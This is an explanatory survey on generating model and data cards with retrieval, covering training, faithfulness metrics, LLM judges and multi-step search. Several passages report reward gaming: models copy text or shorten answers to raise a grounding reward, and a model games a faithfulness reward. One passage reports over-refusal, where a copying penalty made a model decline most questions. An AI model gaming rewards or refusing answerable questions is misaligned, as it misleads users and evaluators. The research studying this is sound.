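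Disagreement between models is also hard to interpret. In tests by Zhang, Peng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B over-answered 48.7% of the time and over-abstained 8.7%, while Olmo-3-7B over-answered 12.2% and over-abstained 48.4%. If they behave the same way on card fields, Llama will often write a paragraph where Olmo reports no evidence, and either could be right.

The editors chose Qwen's draft about 64% of the time, OLMo's 28% to 30% and Llama's 6% to 8%. Llama had been nearly the best model at sorting chunks into fields, so being good at finding evidence doesn't seem to make a model good at writing from it.

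### Training a generator to stay with its sources

Developers can also train the generator. In supervised training, they show it questions and passages with good answers, and adjust its weights to make those answers more likely. To teach it to abstain, they include examples where the passages lack the needed fact and the answer is "I don't know."

Zhang, Peng and colleagues found that adding answerable examples to the training data improved the answers but made the model answer too often when it should have declined. Adding unanswerable examples reduced made-up answers but made the model decline too often. When the two kinds came from different datasets, the model learned to recognise the dataset instead of checking for the evidence. These experiments used reinforcement learning, but supervised training seems open to the same problem. For cards, a sensible precaution would be to train on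 each field twice, once with the relevant passage and once without it.

Preference optimisation works from pairs of answers, and trains the model to favour the better one. Reinforcement learning has the model write several answers and reinforces those with the highest reward. An obvious reward is the share of sentences that the passages support, according to a checking model. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show that models can raise this reward just by copying. It equals

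R = s_a + ρ · (s_c − s_a)

where ρ is the share of sentences the model copies, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the passages support. In one dataset with human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of self-written ones lacked support. At those rates, a model that copied nothing would score 0.878 and one that copied everything 0.981, without its own sentences becoming any more reliable.

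Training produced this behaviour. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's results on questions that need long answers. DPO is a preference method, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The last column shows how often the answer contains the expected facts.

| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words | Refusals | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
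| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 1.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO, penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Every method raised the reward but made the answers shorter, with fewer of the expected facts. The penalty for copying stopped the copying, but the model then refused to answer most questions.

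Pham and colleagues fix this by scoring sentences instead of answers. A sentence earns nothing if the model copied it, if the passages don't support it, or if it is so empty that the checker would accept it from the question alone ("The song was released"). Any other sentence earns

credit = 1 − ln p / ln κ

where p is the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence and κ is the threshold for counting it as supported. The credit rises from 0 at the threshold to 1 when the checker is certain. Training then compares each sentence with all the others sampled for that question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from good neighbours.

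Across four models and five datasets, the median error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, according to a judge that played no part in training, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Two LLM judges compared whole answers and rated them about level with the original model's, so the gain is more in reliability than in overall quality. All five datasets consist of questions rather than card fields, and some card fields, such as licence names, are better copied than rephrased.

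Other researchers reward the reasoning that comes before the answer. In *GRACE* (2026), rewarding only correct answers improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also penalised unfaithful steps in small models, but their answers were only 1.73% more faithful than those from the best competing method.

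Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, trained a model that searches, reads and reasons in turn, and rewarded it when its reasoning used what it had just retrieved. Averaged over seven question sets, faithfulness to the retrieved text rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and exactly correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. When they applied the faithfulness reward from the start, faithfulness reached 0.766 but only 43.3% of answers were exactly correct, which they interpret as the model gaming the reward. They got the better balance by rewarding only correct answers at first, then phasing in the faithfulness reward.

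The same scoring model supplied the reward and measured the gain in faithfulness. It agreed with a human on 91 of 100 examples, but a generator trained against it could learn to exploit its errors, which would inflate the reported gain.

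## How does the evaluator check a text against its sources?

An evaluator compares the generated text either with a reference, such as a card that a person wrote or corrected, or with the passages that the generator worked from. References are useful for research, but a developer whose model has no documentation doesn't have one. Checking against the passages needs no reference, so a system can do it for every new card.

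To see how the methods differ, take BERT's training data again and suppose the retriever found these four chunks:

> Chunk 1 (paper): We pre-train BERT on BooksCorpus (800M words) and English Wikipedia (2,500M words).
>
> Chunk 2 (paper): From Wikipedia we take only running text and ignore lists, tables and headers.
>
> Chunk 3 (paper): GPT trains on BooksCorpus (800M words) alone.
>
> Chunk 4 (README): This example fine-tunes BERT on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset.

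The generator then wrote this paragraph, with its citations in brackets:

> BERT learned from BooksCorpus (800 million words; chunk 1) and English Wikipedia (250 million words; chunk 1). The developers left out Wikipedia's lists and tables (chunk 4). The base version has 110 million parameters.

The figure for Wikipedia is a tenth of what it should be, and the second sentence cites chunk 4 when the evidence is in chunk 2. The last sentence is true, but it isn't in any of the chunks and isn't about training data.

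### Comparing the wording

The oldest measures compare the words of the generated text with those of a reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps:

ROUGE-L = 2L ÷ (g + r)

Here L is the length of that sequence, and g and r are the numbers of words in the generated text and the reference. Suppose the reference is "BERT learned from BooksCorpus (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2,500 million words)", which has 13 words if each number counts as one. Without its citations, the generator's first sentence matches it in 12 of 13 places and scores 0.92, despite the wrong figure. The sentence "The training corpus combined 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia with 800 million words of BooksCorpus" is correct, but it shares a sequence of only five words with the reference and scores 0.34.

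BERTScore compares embeddings instead of exact words. A neural network gives each word an embedding that depends on the words around it, and BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. It averages the cosine similarities of these pairs over the generated words and over the reference words, then combines the two averages into one score. The correct paraphrase would score much better on this measure. The wrong figure would probably lower the score only slightly, though, because different numbers tend to have similar embeddings.

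BERTScore figures from different papers are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues reported overall values between 53 and 57 out of 100, while Zhang and colleagues reported values between 0.10 and 0.20 in *MetaGAI*, where the maximum is normally 1. *MetaGAI* probably used a common rescaling that puts unrelated texts near zero.

### From entailment to claims

An entailment model takes a passage and a statement, and estimates the probability that the passage entails the statement, contradicts it or does neither. It is trained on many pairs that people have labelled. A single digit can change the result, so a good entailment model should classify chunk 1 as contradicting the generator's first sentence.

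A single verdict on a whole sentence can't show that three of its four claims are right and one is wrong, so evaluators first split the text into claims. A language model lists the claims and rewrites each to make sense on its own. For example, "the base version" becomes "the base version of BERT". The evaluator then searches the sources for evidence for each claim.

| Claim | Do the chunks support it? | Does the cited chunk support it? | Is it true? |
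|---|---|---|---|
| BERT learned from BooksCorpus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BooksCorpus has 800 million words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BERT learned from English Wikipedia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Wikipedia text has 250 million words | No, chunk 1 contradicts it | No | No |
| The developers left out Wikipedia's lists and tables | Yes, chunk 2 | No | Yes |
| The base version of BERT has 110 million parameters | No | No citation | Yes |

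The usual definition of faithfulness follows directly:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims = 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67

Accuracy is higher, at 5 ÷ 6 or 0.83, because the parameter count is true even though the chunks don't contain it.

The result depends on how finely the language model splits the text. If it had kept each corpus together with its size, there would be four claims, the chunks would support two of them, and the same paragraph would have a faithfulness of 0.50. Faithfulness scores are comparable only when the same splitter produced the claims.

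Citations have two scores of their own. If each citation counts once for every claim it covers, the paragraph has five:

citation recall = claims that their cited chunks support ÷ all claims = 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50

citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60

When citation recall is low, readers can't verify much of the text from its citations, and when citation precision is low, they waste time checking many citations that don't help verify it.

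Three more scores help to locate a fault. In their simplest form they are:

answer relevance = claims that address the question ÷ all claims = 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83

context precision = useful chunks ÷ retrieved chunks = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50

context relevance = useful sentences ÷ all sentences in the chunks = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50

The last two are equal here only because every chunk is one sentence long. Real chunks contain many sentences that don't help. For the question asking for a summary of the model, Liu and colleagues found a context relevance of about 13 out of 100 for all seven language models, while context precision ranged from 21 to 35.

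GPT-4 was the judge, and the measures came from Ragas, a 2023 framework by Shahul Es and colleagues. To score answer relevance, Ragas has a language model read the answer and write questions it might be answering, then measures how similar those questions are to the real one. A fluent answer to the right question gets nearly full marks for relevance even if most of it is invented. Relevance barely separated the seven models, with every score on the five main questions between 89 and 94, while faithfulness ranged from 32 to 86.

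A single score can't describe a system. Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAG-TESTER* that a response can be relevant but unfaithful, or faithful but incomplete, and that a generator can misread a passage that the retriever found correctly. A score for the final answer alone wouldn't show which of these happened.

### When passages disagree

Most claim checkers ask a language model whether the passages support a claim. This is difficult when the sources conflict, for example when a README and a paper give different sizes because the README describes a newer release. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) handles conflicts by calculating a probability for each claim.

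Every claim starts at 0.5, since the checker knows nothing about it yet. An entailment check then compares the claim with each passage. Suppose one passage entails the claim with a probability of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a probability of 0.9. The checker multiplies the evidence for each possibility and compares the results:

if the claim is true: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

if the claim is false: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

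probability that it is true = 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31

FactReasoner also gives each passage a 1% chance of being wrong, which raises the claim's probability to 0.32. In Marinescu and colleagues' example, a third passage then contradicts the second, so the second counts for less and the claim's probability rises to 0.59. A claim that no passage supports or contradicts stays at 0.5.

The test used 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Human annotators labelled the claims, about 31 per biography, and found that Wikipedia supported 62% of them. The table shows how well different checkers reproduced those labels. F1 combines the share of a checker's "supported" verdicts that were right with the share of supported claims it found. The last column is the average error in the faithfulness score of a whole biography.

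| Checker | Model that compares claim and passage | F1 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| FactVerify | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| VeriScore | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| FactReasoner, each claim with its own passages | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| FactReasoner, each claim with all passages | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| FactReasoner, each claim with its own passages | Small entailment model | 0.66 | 0.25 |
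| FactReasoner, each claim with all passages | Small entailment model | 0.53 | 0.34 |

The improvement seems to come more from pooling the passages than from the probabilities. When FactReasoner used only the passages fetched for each claim, it was no better than two of the three prompted checkers. It outperformed them once it compared every claim with every passage, because a passage fetched for one claim often settles another. The test doesn't show how the prompted checkers would have done with the same pool. Comparing the passages with each other as well didn't improve the results, mostly because the passages agreed.

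In the last two rows, pooling made the small entailment model worse, even though it was built for fact verification. It found contradictions for 16 claims in an average biography, although only about 11 were unsupported. Llama found contradictions for two. Each extra passage is another chance of a false alarm, so a weak entailment model becomes less reliable as it reads more evidence. This model dates from 2021, and newer entailment models may be considerably better.

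Pooling also takes a lot of computation. With three passages per claim, a biography of 31 claims could need up to 2,883 comparisons, whereas a prompted checker makes 31 calls. A single card field needs far fewer comparisons. The BERT paragraph has six claims and four chunks, so it needs 24.

Any such score also depends on which sources the evaluator can search. Marinescu and colleagues checked one set of answers to history questions twice with the same Llama-based checker, which found support for 45% of the claims on Wikipedia and 76% in Google results. Similarly, an evaluator that reads only the source paper will mark down a card for correct facts that came from the repository.

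### Do the scores agree with people?

CardGen's results allow a direct comparison of the measures. Liu and colleagues scored cards from seven language models automatically, using the retrieved chunks as the text to compare against, and had people rate the accuracy of a sample of 50 cards. Their published averages give the following correlations across the seven models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

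| Measure | Correlation with human accuracy ratings |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | −0.32 |
| BERTScore | −0.02 |
| Entailment model | 0.83 |
| Faithfulness as judged by GPT-4, five main questions | 0.80 |

With only seven models, a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to nearly 1. Still, it makes sense that the two measures that check whether the sources support the text follow people's ratings, while the two that compare wording don't. ROUGE-L, for example, ranked Llama 2 7B second, although people rated its cards the least accurate.

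The much larger *MetaGAI* benchmark, which compares generated cards with reference cards, supports the same conclusion. Among ten models, Mistral-Small had the highest ROUGE-L on data cards (0.270), but LLM judges rated its quality only 3.26 out of 5. Qwen3-30B-A3B had a ROUGE-L of 0.246 and a quality score of 4.30. Zhang and colleagues attribute Mistral's result to verbatim copying. Across all ten models, the correlation between ROUGE-L and quality is −0.13 for both data cards and model cards, so ROUGE-L barely predicts quality, and Zhang and colleagues overstate the relationship when they call it inverse.

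### How far to trust an LLM judge

Language models produce the quality scores in *MetaGAI*, so the scores are only as reliable as those models. In *AdaQE-CG*, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano and Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite rate cards from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Two groups of three master's students used the same scale and qualities to rate a sample of cards covering 50 models and 50 datasets. The table shows the rank correlation between the two language models and between the two student groups.

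| Quality | Two LLM judges | Two groups of students |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.215 | 0.509 |
| Relevance | 0.228 | 0.204 |
| Accuracy | 0.204 | 0.358 |
| Consistency | 0.118 | 0.310 |
| Usefulness | 0.331 | 0.446 |

The students agreed with each other more than the LLMs did on everything except relevance. This may be partly because the LLMs used a narrower range of scores. Their averages for the different systems all fell between 3.7 and 4.9, while the students' ran from 2.1 to 4.7. When scores are close together, small random differences can change how the systems rank.

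The LLMs' preferences also differed from those of both student groups, which ranked human-written cards first on every quality. Gemini ranked human-written model cards last on every quality, though by small margins. One possible reason is that language models favour text that resembles their own.

Judges can also differ greatly from one another. For *MetaGAI*, two PhD students scored three versions of 100 cards, and their scores correlated at 0.44. Llama-3.3-70B correlated with the two students at 0.68 and 0.49, and Qwen3-235B at 0.70 and 0.37, so both models matched the first student better than the second student did. GPT-OSS-120B correlated at only 0.09 and 0.19. These figures combine edited and unedited cards, which makes agreement easier because a judge can raise its correlation by noticing that one version is much better than another.

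Zhang and colleagues average the three judges' scores to reduce the bias of any single judge. Averaging works well when judges make different mistakes about the same thing, but GPT-OSS-120B's scores hardly follow people's. It mostly adds noise, and the benchmark would probably be more reliable without it. Nobody could have predicted this from the model's size, so developers need to compare a judge with human labels on their own kind of document before relying on it.

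A medical study had a more encouraging result. Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, put 150 patient-style questions, most of them about recovery from surgery, to four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the faithfulness of the answers, and so did a clinician who didn't know which version had written them. The rank correlation between their ratings was 0.90 for the unmodified model, 0.82 for the version with retrieval, and 0.73 for the best version, which combined retrieval with extra training.

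The judge's task was easier there than with model cards. It compared each answer with an expert's reference answer, so "faithfulness" meant agreement with that reference rather than with retrieved passages. The unmodified model also answered 30 questions unrelated to surgery that it should have declined, and such failures are easy to spot. The falling correlation is partly another effect of bunched scores, because the best version's answers varied only half as much in quality. It is still a practical problem, because LLM judges are good at telling a bad system from a decent one, but people usually want them to tell two decent systems apart.

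In *RAG-TESTER*, Maiztegui and colleagues present a tool that writes test questions for retrieval systems and uses a language model to decide whether each answer is a failure. It detected 21,633 failures in 72,000 runs (30.0%), against 20,293 (28.2%) with a simpler way of writing questions. They acknowledge that an LLM judge can be wrong or inconsistent. The gap is small enough that a judge slightly harsher on one set of questions could account for much of it.

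### Evaluators that correct the text

An evaluator can also send its findings back so that the system fixes the text before anyone reads it. Auto-BenchmarkCard, by Hofmann and colleagues, does this for benchmark cards. A language model drafts the card from the benchmark's catalogue entry, Hugging Face page and paper, and a separate tool adds possible risks from a standard list. A splitter breaks the draft into atomic statements, following a prompt written for benchmark cards so that each statement can be tested. To find evidence for a statement, the system searches the collected material by keyword and by embedding, and a language model grades and reorders the results. FactReasoner then scores the statements, and the weakest go to a person or back to a language model for rewriting.

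If the entailment model assigns 95% probability to its verdicts on the BERT paragraph, FactReasoner would score "BERT learned from BooksCorpus" at 0.94 and the wrong Wikipedia figure at 0.06. The parameter count would stay at 0.5. Many of the risks from the standard list would probably also score 0.5, because a benchmark's own documents seldom discuss them. A threshold above 0.5 would send every claim with that score to review.

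The rewriting step should help, since the language model receives a few relevant passages instead of everything at once, but Hofmann and colleagues do not report measuring how much a card improves. The closest later test is *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026), by another IBM team that also builds on FactReasoner, although it corrects answers to questions rather than cards. A language model receives the false claims with the evidence about them, corrects those claims and removes the ones that have no evidence for or against them. FactReasoner scores the result, and the cycle repeats until the score is high enough or stops rising.

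They ran it on 200 explanations of everyday topics, drawn from a set in which about half the answers contain deliberate errors. The table shows the share of supported claims for this method and for a simple alternative in which the language model rewrites the answer from memory.

| Language model | Before | Rewritten from memory | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
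| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Granite-4.0-Small | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

FactCorrector raised the share by 0.21 on average, but rewriting from memory already raised it by 0.17. The questions came from a public Reddit forum, so the answers may well have been in the models' training data. On biographies, FactCorrector improved the text for all four models, while rewriting from memory made it worse for two of them. A card for a little-known model is more like the biographies, because the language model's training data contains little about it, so evidence should matter more.

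The scores are inflated because FactReasoner both guided the corrections and graded them. Human evaluators found more mixed results in 30 answers, which averaged 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 right ones each. FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims but preserved only 60.9% of the right ones, and 27.7% of the right ones were not preserved at all. Per answer, it fixed roughly 1.6 errors and lost 1.2 correct claims. A lost claim isn't necessarily a new error, since the system may have deleted it, but losing correct information still makes documentation worse.

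In a second experiment, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave the system 100 true claims, each with some passages that supported it and some that conflicted with it. According to an LLM judge, the system preserved the meaning in 87% of cases with Mixtral, 78% with Granite and 60% with Llama. So a corrector can change the meaning of a true statement when its sources disagree. This is a good reason to use Auto-BenchmarkCard's other option, sending flagged statements to a person, at least where a paper and its repository conflict.

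*MetaGAI*'s editor corrects text without splitting it into claims. It discards any of the three drafts that describes the wrong model, checks the evidence and writes a final entry of one to three sentences. The two PhD students scored the unedited cards 3.71 and 2.97 out of 5. Their scores rose to 4.48 and 3.67 with GPT-OSS-20B as the editor, and to 4.36 and 3.80 with a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model.

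Both students saw a clear improvement, but it is hard to say how much of it came from checking. The unedited cards were the longest of the three drafts, not the best, and the editors were at least about twice the size of the drafting models. The editors merged drafts in only 5% to 20% of cases and otherwise picked one. In a separate test on the same cards, the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote directly from the paper with no editor, and the students gave it 4.36 and 3.46, close to the scores for small models with an editor. Two of the LLM judges scored the edited cards much higher than the unedited ones, while GPT-OSS-120B scored them almost the same, consistent with its poor agreement with people.

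### What a claim check can't find

All these checks start from the claims in the text, so they can't detect what it leaves out. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a card that lists only "Portuguese" for a benchmark that is mainly in English and Spanish. The splitter produces only the claim about Portuguese, which the evidence supports, so faithfulness is 1 ÷ 1 even though the card omits the two main languages.

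Correcting a text can make its omissions worse. Deleting the two unsupported claims from the BERT paragraph raises its faithfulness from 0.67 to 1, but the card then gives no size for the larger corpus. Deleting everything except the first claim also gives a score of 1. An evaluator that rewards only faithfulness therefore favors short, cautious text, and generators trained on that reward exploit this weakness.

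One remedy is to add a measure that counts supported claims up to a target K:

recall at K = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

Marinescu and colleagues set K, the target number of claims, to the median in each dataset. This penalises short answers but doesn't check which claims an answer includes, so a card could reach the target with supported but trivial claims and still omit the main languages.

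Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also use a measure that works from the required content:

comprehensiveness = facts the text covers ÷ (facts it covers + facts it misses)

The language field covers one of three facts in the source, so it scores 0.33, and the omission is now visible. Listing the facts is difficult because a paper contains thousands, and most of them don't belong on a card. If a language model writes the list, it can miss the same facts the generator missed.

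For cards, the template helps build the list of facts to check. An evaluator can take the question for each field, extract the facts in the sources that answer it, and check whether the field contains them. The list could also be built the way Maiztegui and colleagues write test questions in *RAG-TESTER*. They divide a document into sections and write questions from different sections, so that no large part of it goes untested. The same method would reveal a card that draws everything from the abstract and ignores the limitations section. Somebody still has to decide which facts matter most, which is the difficulty in the "English and Spanish, but some Portuguese" example.

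## What does retrieving in several steps add?

A retriever that searches once depends on a single query. If the query's wording is wrong, the evidence never reaches the generator. Multi-step retrieval splits the search into stages or rounds. There are four designs, which many systems combine.

| Design | What the system does | Example for BERT's card |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | Chooses likely sections, then searches the chunks inside them | Looks under "Pre-training BERT" first |
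| Splitting | Breaks a question into parts and searches for each | "Which corpora?" and "How did the developers filter them?" |
| Rewriting | Replaces the question with text closer to the passage it should match | Searches for "The model learned from books and web pages" |
| Searching again | Reads the first results, then writes a new query | Finds the name BooksCorpus, then searches for it |

Repeated searching is the only design that uses the results of one search to guide the next. Systems that narrow, split or rewrite a query usually do so before retrieving any evidence. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, point out that a system that prepares its query in advance can't detect its own mistakes. It still returns an answer, but the answer is weaker and doesn't show where the evidence was lost.

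### CardGen's retriever

CardGen splits, narrows and rewrites. For the "training data" field of BERT's card, it works like this:

1. A language model splits the field's question into sub-questions, such as which corpora BERT learned from and how the developers prepared them.
2. The model reads the section headings of the paper and the README, without the text below them, and picks the sections most likely to hold the answer.
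3. It answers each sub-question from memory.
4. The retriever uses this invented answer as its query, and takes most of its twelve chunks from the chosen sections.

HyDE, a technique from a 2023 paper by Luyu Gao and colleagues, has a model invent an answer to the question and uses it only as a search query, so the generator never receives it. This works because a passage usually looks more like an answer than like a question. Suppose the question is what BERT was trained on, and the model guesses "a large corpus of news and web pages". The guess is wrong, but its embedding is probably closer than the question's to that of the sentence about BooksCorpus and Wikipedia.

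Choosing good chunks matters because CardGen's chunks are short, so the generator receives about 7% of the paper and README. Liu and colleagues set the chunk size to 512 without giving a unit. The unit is presumably characters, since the twelve chunks in one test came to about 614 words, or 51 words each.

To test the narrowing, they dropped the choice of sections and took the twelve best chunks from the whole paper and README. GPT-3.5 judged the results:

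| Model | Context precision, one step | Context precision, two steps | Change | Change in context relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 44.03 | 44.67 | +0.64 | +0.42 |
| Llama 2 70B | 42.94 | 44.03 | +1.09 | +0.73 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.47 | 41.91 | −1.56 | +0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.75 | 45.24 | +1.49 | +0.17 |

These differences are tiny. Context precision rose by 0.4 points on average, or roughly one more useful chunk for every 20 questions, and the one loss is larger than any gain. Liu and colleagues call the improvement marginal but consistent and conclude that narrowing is the better method. Without confidence intervals, I don't think the figures support a conclusion either way. Neither score measures recall, which would fall if the system guessed the wrong sections. Both versions also searched with invented answers, which may already have matched chunks in the right sections, leaving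 little for narrowing to add.

The invented answer had a larger effect, though not on every field. Liu and colleagues compared it with searching for the original question:

| Field | Faithfulness, original question | Faithfulness, invented answer | Change | Change in context precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 75.18 | 81.93 | +6.75 | +7.49 |
| Description | 75.00 | 79.30 | +4.30 | +1.01 |
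| Results summary | 71.45 | 72.66 | +1.21 | +0.24 |
| Direct use | 40.61 | 41.23 | +0.62 | +3.20 |
| Bias, risks and limitations | 48.95 | 46.42 | −2.53 | −0.26 |

The average gain in faithfulness is 2.1 points, far less than the 8 to 27 points from changing the generator.

The pattern across fields makes sense because a language model can write a plausible summary of almost any model, much like an abstract, but will describe the risks only in generic terms. Its phrases about biased or harmful output may match passages that have little to do with the documented model's actual flaws. Liu and colleagues also suspect that unrelated material in the invented answers explains the lower scores.

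Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026) found the same unevenness outside model cards in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, where they searched four collections with and without invented answers. They scored the rankings from 0 to 100, with more credit for relevant results near the top. On FEVER, where the query is a factual claim to check, invented answers raised the score from 66.2 to 81.1. On general questions the score barely changed (43.7 to 43.9), and on financial questions and a grammar forum it fell by 1.8 and 3.0 points. Card fields are questions, so the small changes are probably a better guide than the FEVER result to what a card generator would gain.

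### AdaQE-CG's loop

Unlike CardGen, *AdaQE-CG* checks whether its search found the information a field requires, and searches again if something is missing. For each field, a reranker orders the sections of the paper and a language model writes an answer from the best ones. The model then checks whether the answer is complete. If it isn't, the model writes a new query for the missing information, using a list of earlier queries to avoid repeating them.

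From the second round on, the model also scores how much the new answer improves on the previous one, from 0 to 3. A round that scores 0 or 1 counts as weak. The loop stops after two weak rounds in a row, or after ten rounds in all.

*AdaQE-CG*'s "training data" field covers the corpora, filtering, the groups of people represented, languages, consent and evaluation datasets. A run for BERT might look like this, with invented queries and scores:

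| Round | Query | New information | Complete? | Gain | Weak rounds in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What data did BERT learn from? | BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia, with sizes | No | – | 0 |
| 2 | How did the developers filter the text? | They left out lists, tables and headers | No | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Which datasets did they use for evaluation? | GLUE, SQuAD and SWAG | No | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | Which groups of people does the text represent? | None | No | 0 | 1 |
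| 5 | Did the writers of the text consent? | None | No | 0 | 2, so the loop stops |

The last two rounds find nothing because BERT's paper doesn't discuss those topics. The model can't detect this before searching, so a field that needs information missing from the paper always takes at least three rounds, one for a first answer and two for weak attempts to improve it.

One weakness of the published algorithm is that it stores the answer from the last round, even when that round scored 0. In the procedure as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the model writes each answer from that round's query and chunks, so the answer in round 5 could omit the corpora found in round 1. Collecting the evidence from all rounds before writing the answer, as some other systems do, would avoid this omission.

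The loop calls a language model many times. The paper's description suggests that one call both checks for completeness and writes the next query. If so, the run above takes 14 calls, and a model card with eight fields could take up to 232, not counting the reranker's work.

Zhang and colleagues tested the loop on 600 model cards and 600 data cards by comparing each round's answer with the previous one. The extra rounds improved each of five qualities by an average of 12% to 16% on model cards, but only 1% to 2% on data cards.

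The judge, Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite, also wrote the cards and, it seems, scored the gains inside the loop. A loop that continues as long as Gemini scores a gain will tend to produce answers that Gemini rates as improved. Comparing neighbouring rounds also doesn't show how the final card compares with one written from a good single search.

The stopping rule seems to work unevenly across fields. On fields about responsible AI, searches soon stopped for most cards, probably because the papers contain little on the subject. But on "Model Details" and "Dataset Structure", searches for 430 to 520 of the 600 cards were still running in round ten, so the ten-round limit ended most searches for those fields.

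The extra rounds also don't seem to explain why *AdaQE-CG* scored better than CardGen. In the scores from two LLM judges, it led by 0.24 to 0.30 points out of 5 on data cards, where the rounds added almost nothing, but by at most 0.03 on model cards, where they supposedly added the most. The lead could come from the reranker, the longer chunks or the second module.

### Filling gaps from other models' cards

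When the loop leaves a field empty, *AdaQE-CG*'s second module fills it from the cards of similar models. It starts with a pool of popular cards that rank in the top 10% for completeness (top 30% for data cards). It keeps those whose tags, such as task and architecture, overlap enough with the new model's, and a reranker picks up to ten. A language model then writes the missing field using the same field in the selected cards.

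The prompt sorts fields into three groups: those that similar models plausibly share, such as intended use and limitations; general ones, such as ethical considerations; and unique ones, such as the developer's name and contact details. The module must never copy unique fields.

Zhang and colleagues report that the module raised the quality scores of 128 of 243 model cards (52.7%) and 134 of 237 data cards (56.5%). They list another 60 model cards and 94 data cards as having "no improvement". They count ties separately, so the module probably lowered the scores of these cards, including about 40% of all the data cards.

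Their own example, a card for a coding model called OpenHands LM, shows a more basic problem. The module filled in the model's licence as MIT, a common licence that allows almost any use, and the card marks this entry as coming from other cards. The licence may well be right, but other models' licences aren't evidence for it. Developers choose a licence for each model, so two models with the same architecture can have different ones. In the evaluator's terms, a passage about one model's licence doesn't entail anything about another's. If nine in ten similar models use MIT, the guess will be wrong for the tenth, and a company that relies on it could break the terms of the actual licence.

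The same applies to limitations, although the guess is more reasonable there. Most language models make things up, so a warning about it in the card is probably accurate. But nobody tested this model for it, and a reader could take the warning as a finding. If the field is empty, the reader at least knows to ask the developer. It would be better to use similar cards to decide what to look for, such as a known weakness of the architecture, and then search the paper for evidence of it.

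### From fixed loops to model-directed search

Searching again is most useful when the second query depends on the first answer. For example, OpenHands LM builds on Qwen2.5-Coder. Describing all the data behind OpenHands LM in a model card takes one search to find the base model's name and another, in a different paper, to find what that model was trained on. Rewording the first query can't replace the second search, because the base model's name isn't known until the first search is done.

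Two methods from 2023 established the approach. IRCoT, by Trivedi and colleagues, has a language model reason one step at a time and uses each step as the next query. ITER-RETGEN, by Zhihong Shao and colleagues, has the model write a full answer, uses that answer as the next query, and then has the model write a new answer. The first answer serves the same purpose as CardGen's invented answer, but ITER-RETGEN's model receives some evidence before writing it.

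A full answer is a noisy search query because it includes parts that are already settled. FAIR-RAG, a system by Aghajani Asl and colleagues, therefore turns the question into a checklist, marks the items that the collected evidence confirms, and searches only for the rest.

*SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of such systems, separates iterative retrieval from self-refining retrieval, in which the system also criticises its evidence and drafts. Self-RAG (2023) is a self-refining system whose model was trained to produce special markers that start a search or grade a passage.

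In newer systems, the model controls the search. Tang and colleagues call a system "agentic" if the model chooses during the task whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. A system whose steps were fixed by a designer is a pipeline, even when it loops. By this definition, *AdaQE-CG* is still mostly a pipeline, because the model judges its answers but can't change the procedure.

Search-o1 lets a model search whenever it lacks information it needs while reasoning. A-RAG has the model move through a hierarchy of document parts. Search-R1 uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to search, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes many similar methods. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't show which of several searches helped, so researchers have begun to reward individual searches. The retriever needs different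 training too. *Agentic-R* (2026) points out that developers usually train retrievers on questions with known answers, but in multi-step search the model writes its own intermediate queries, which have no known answers.

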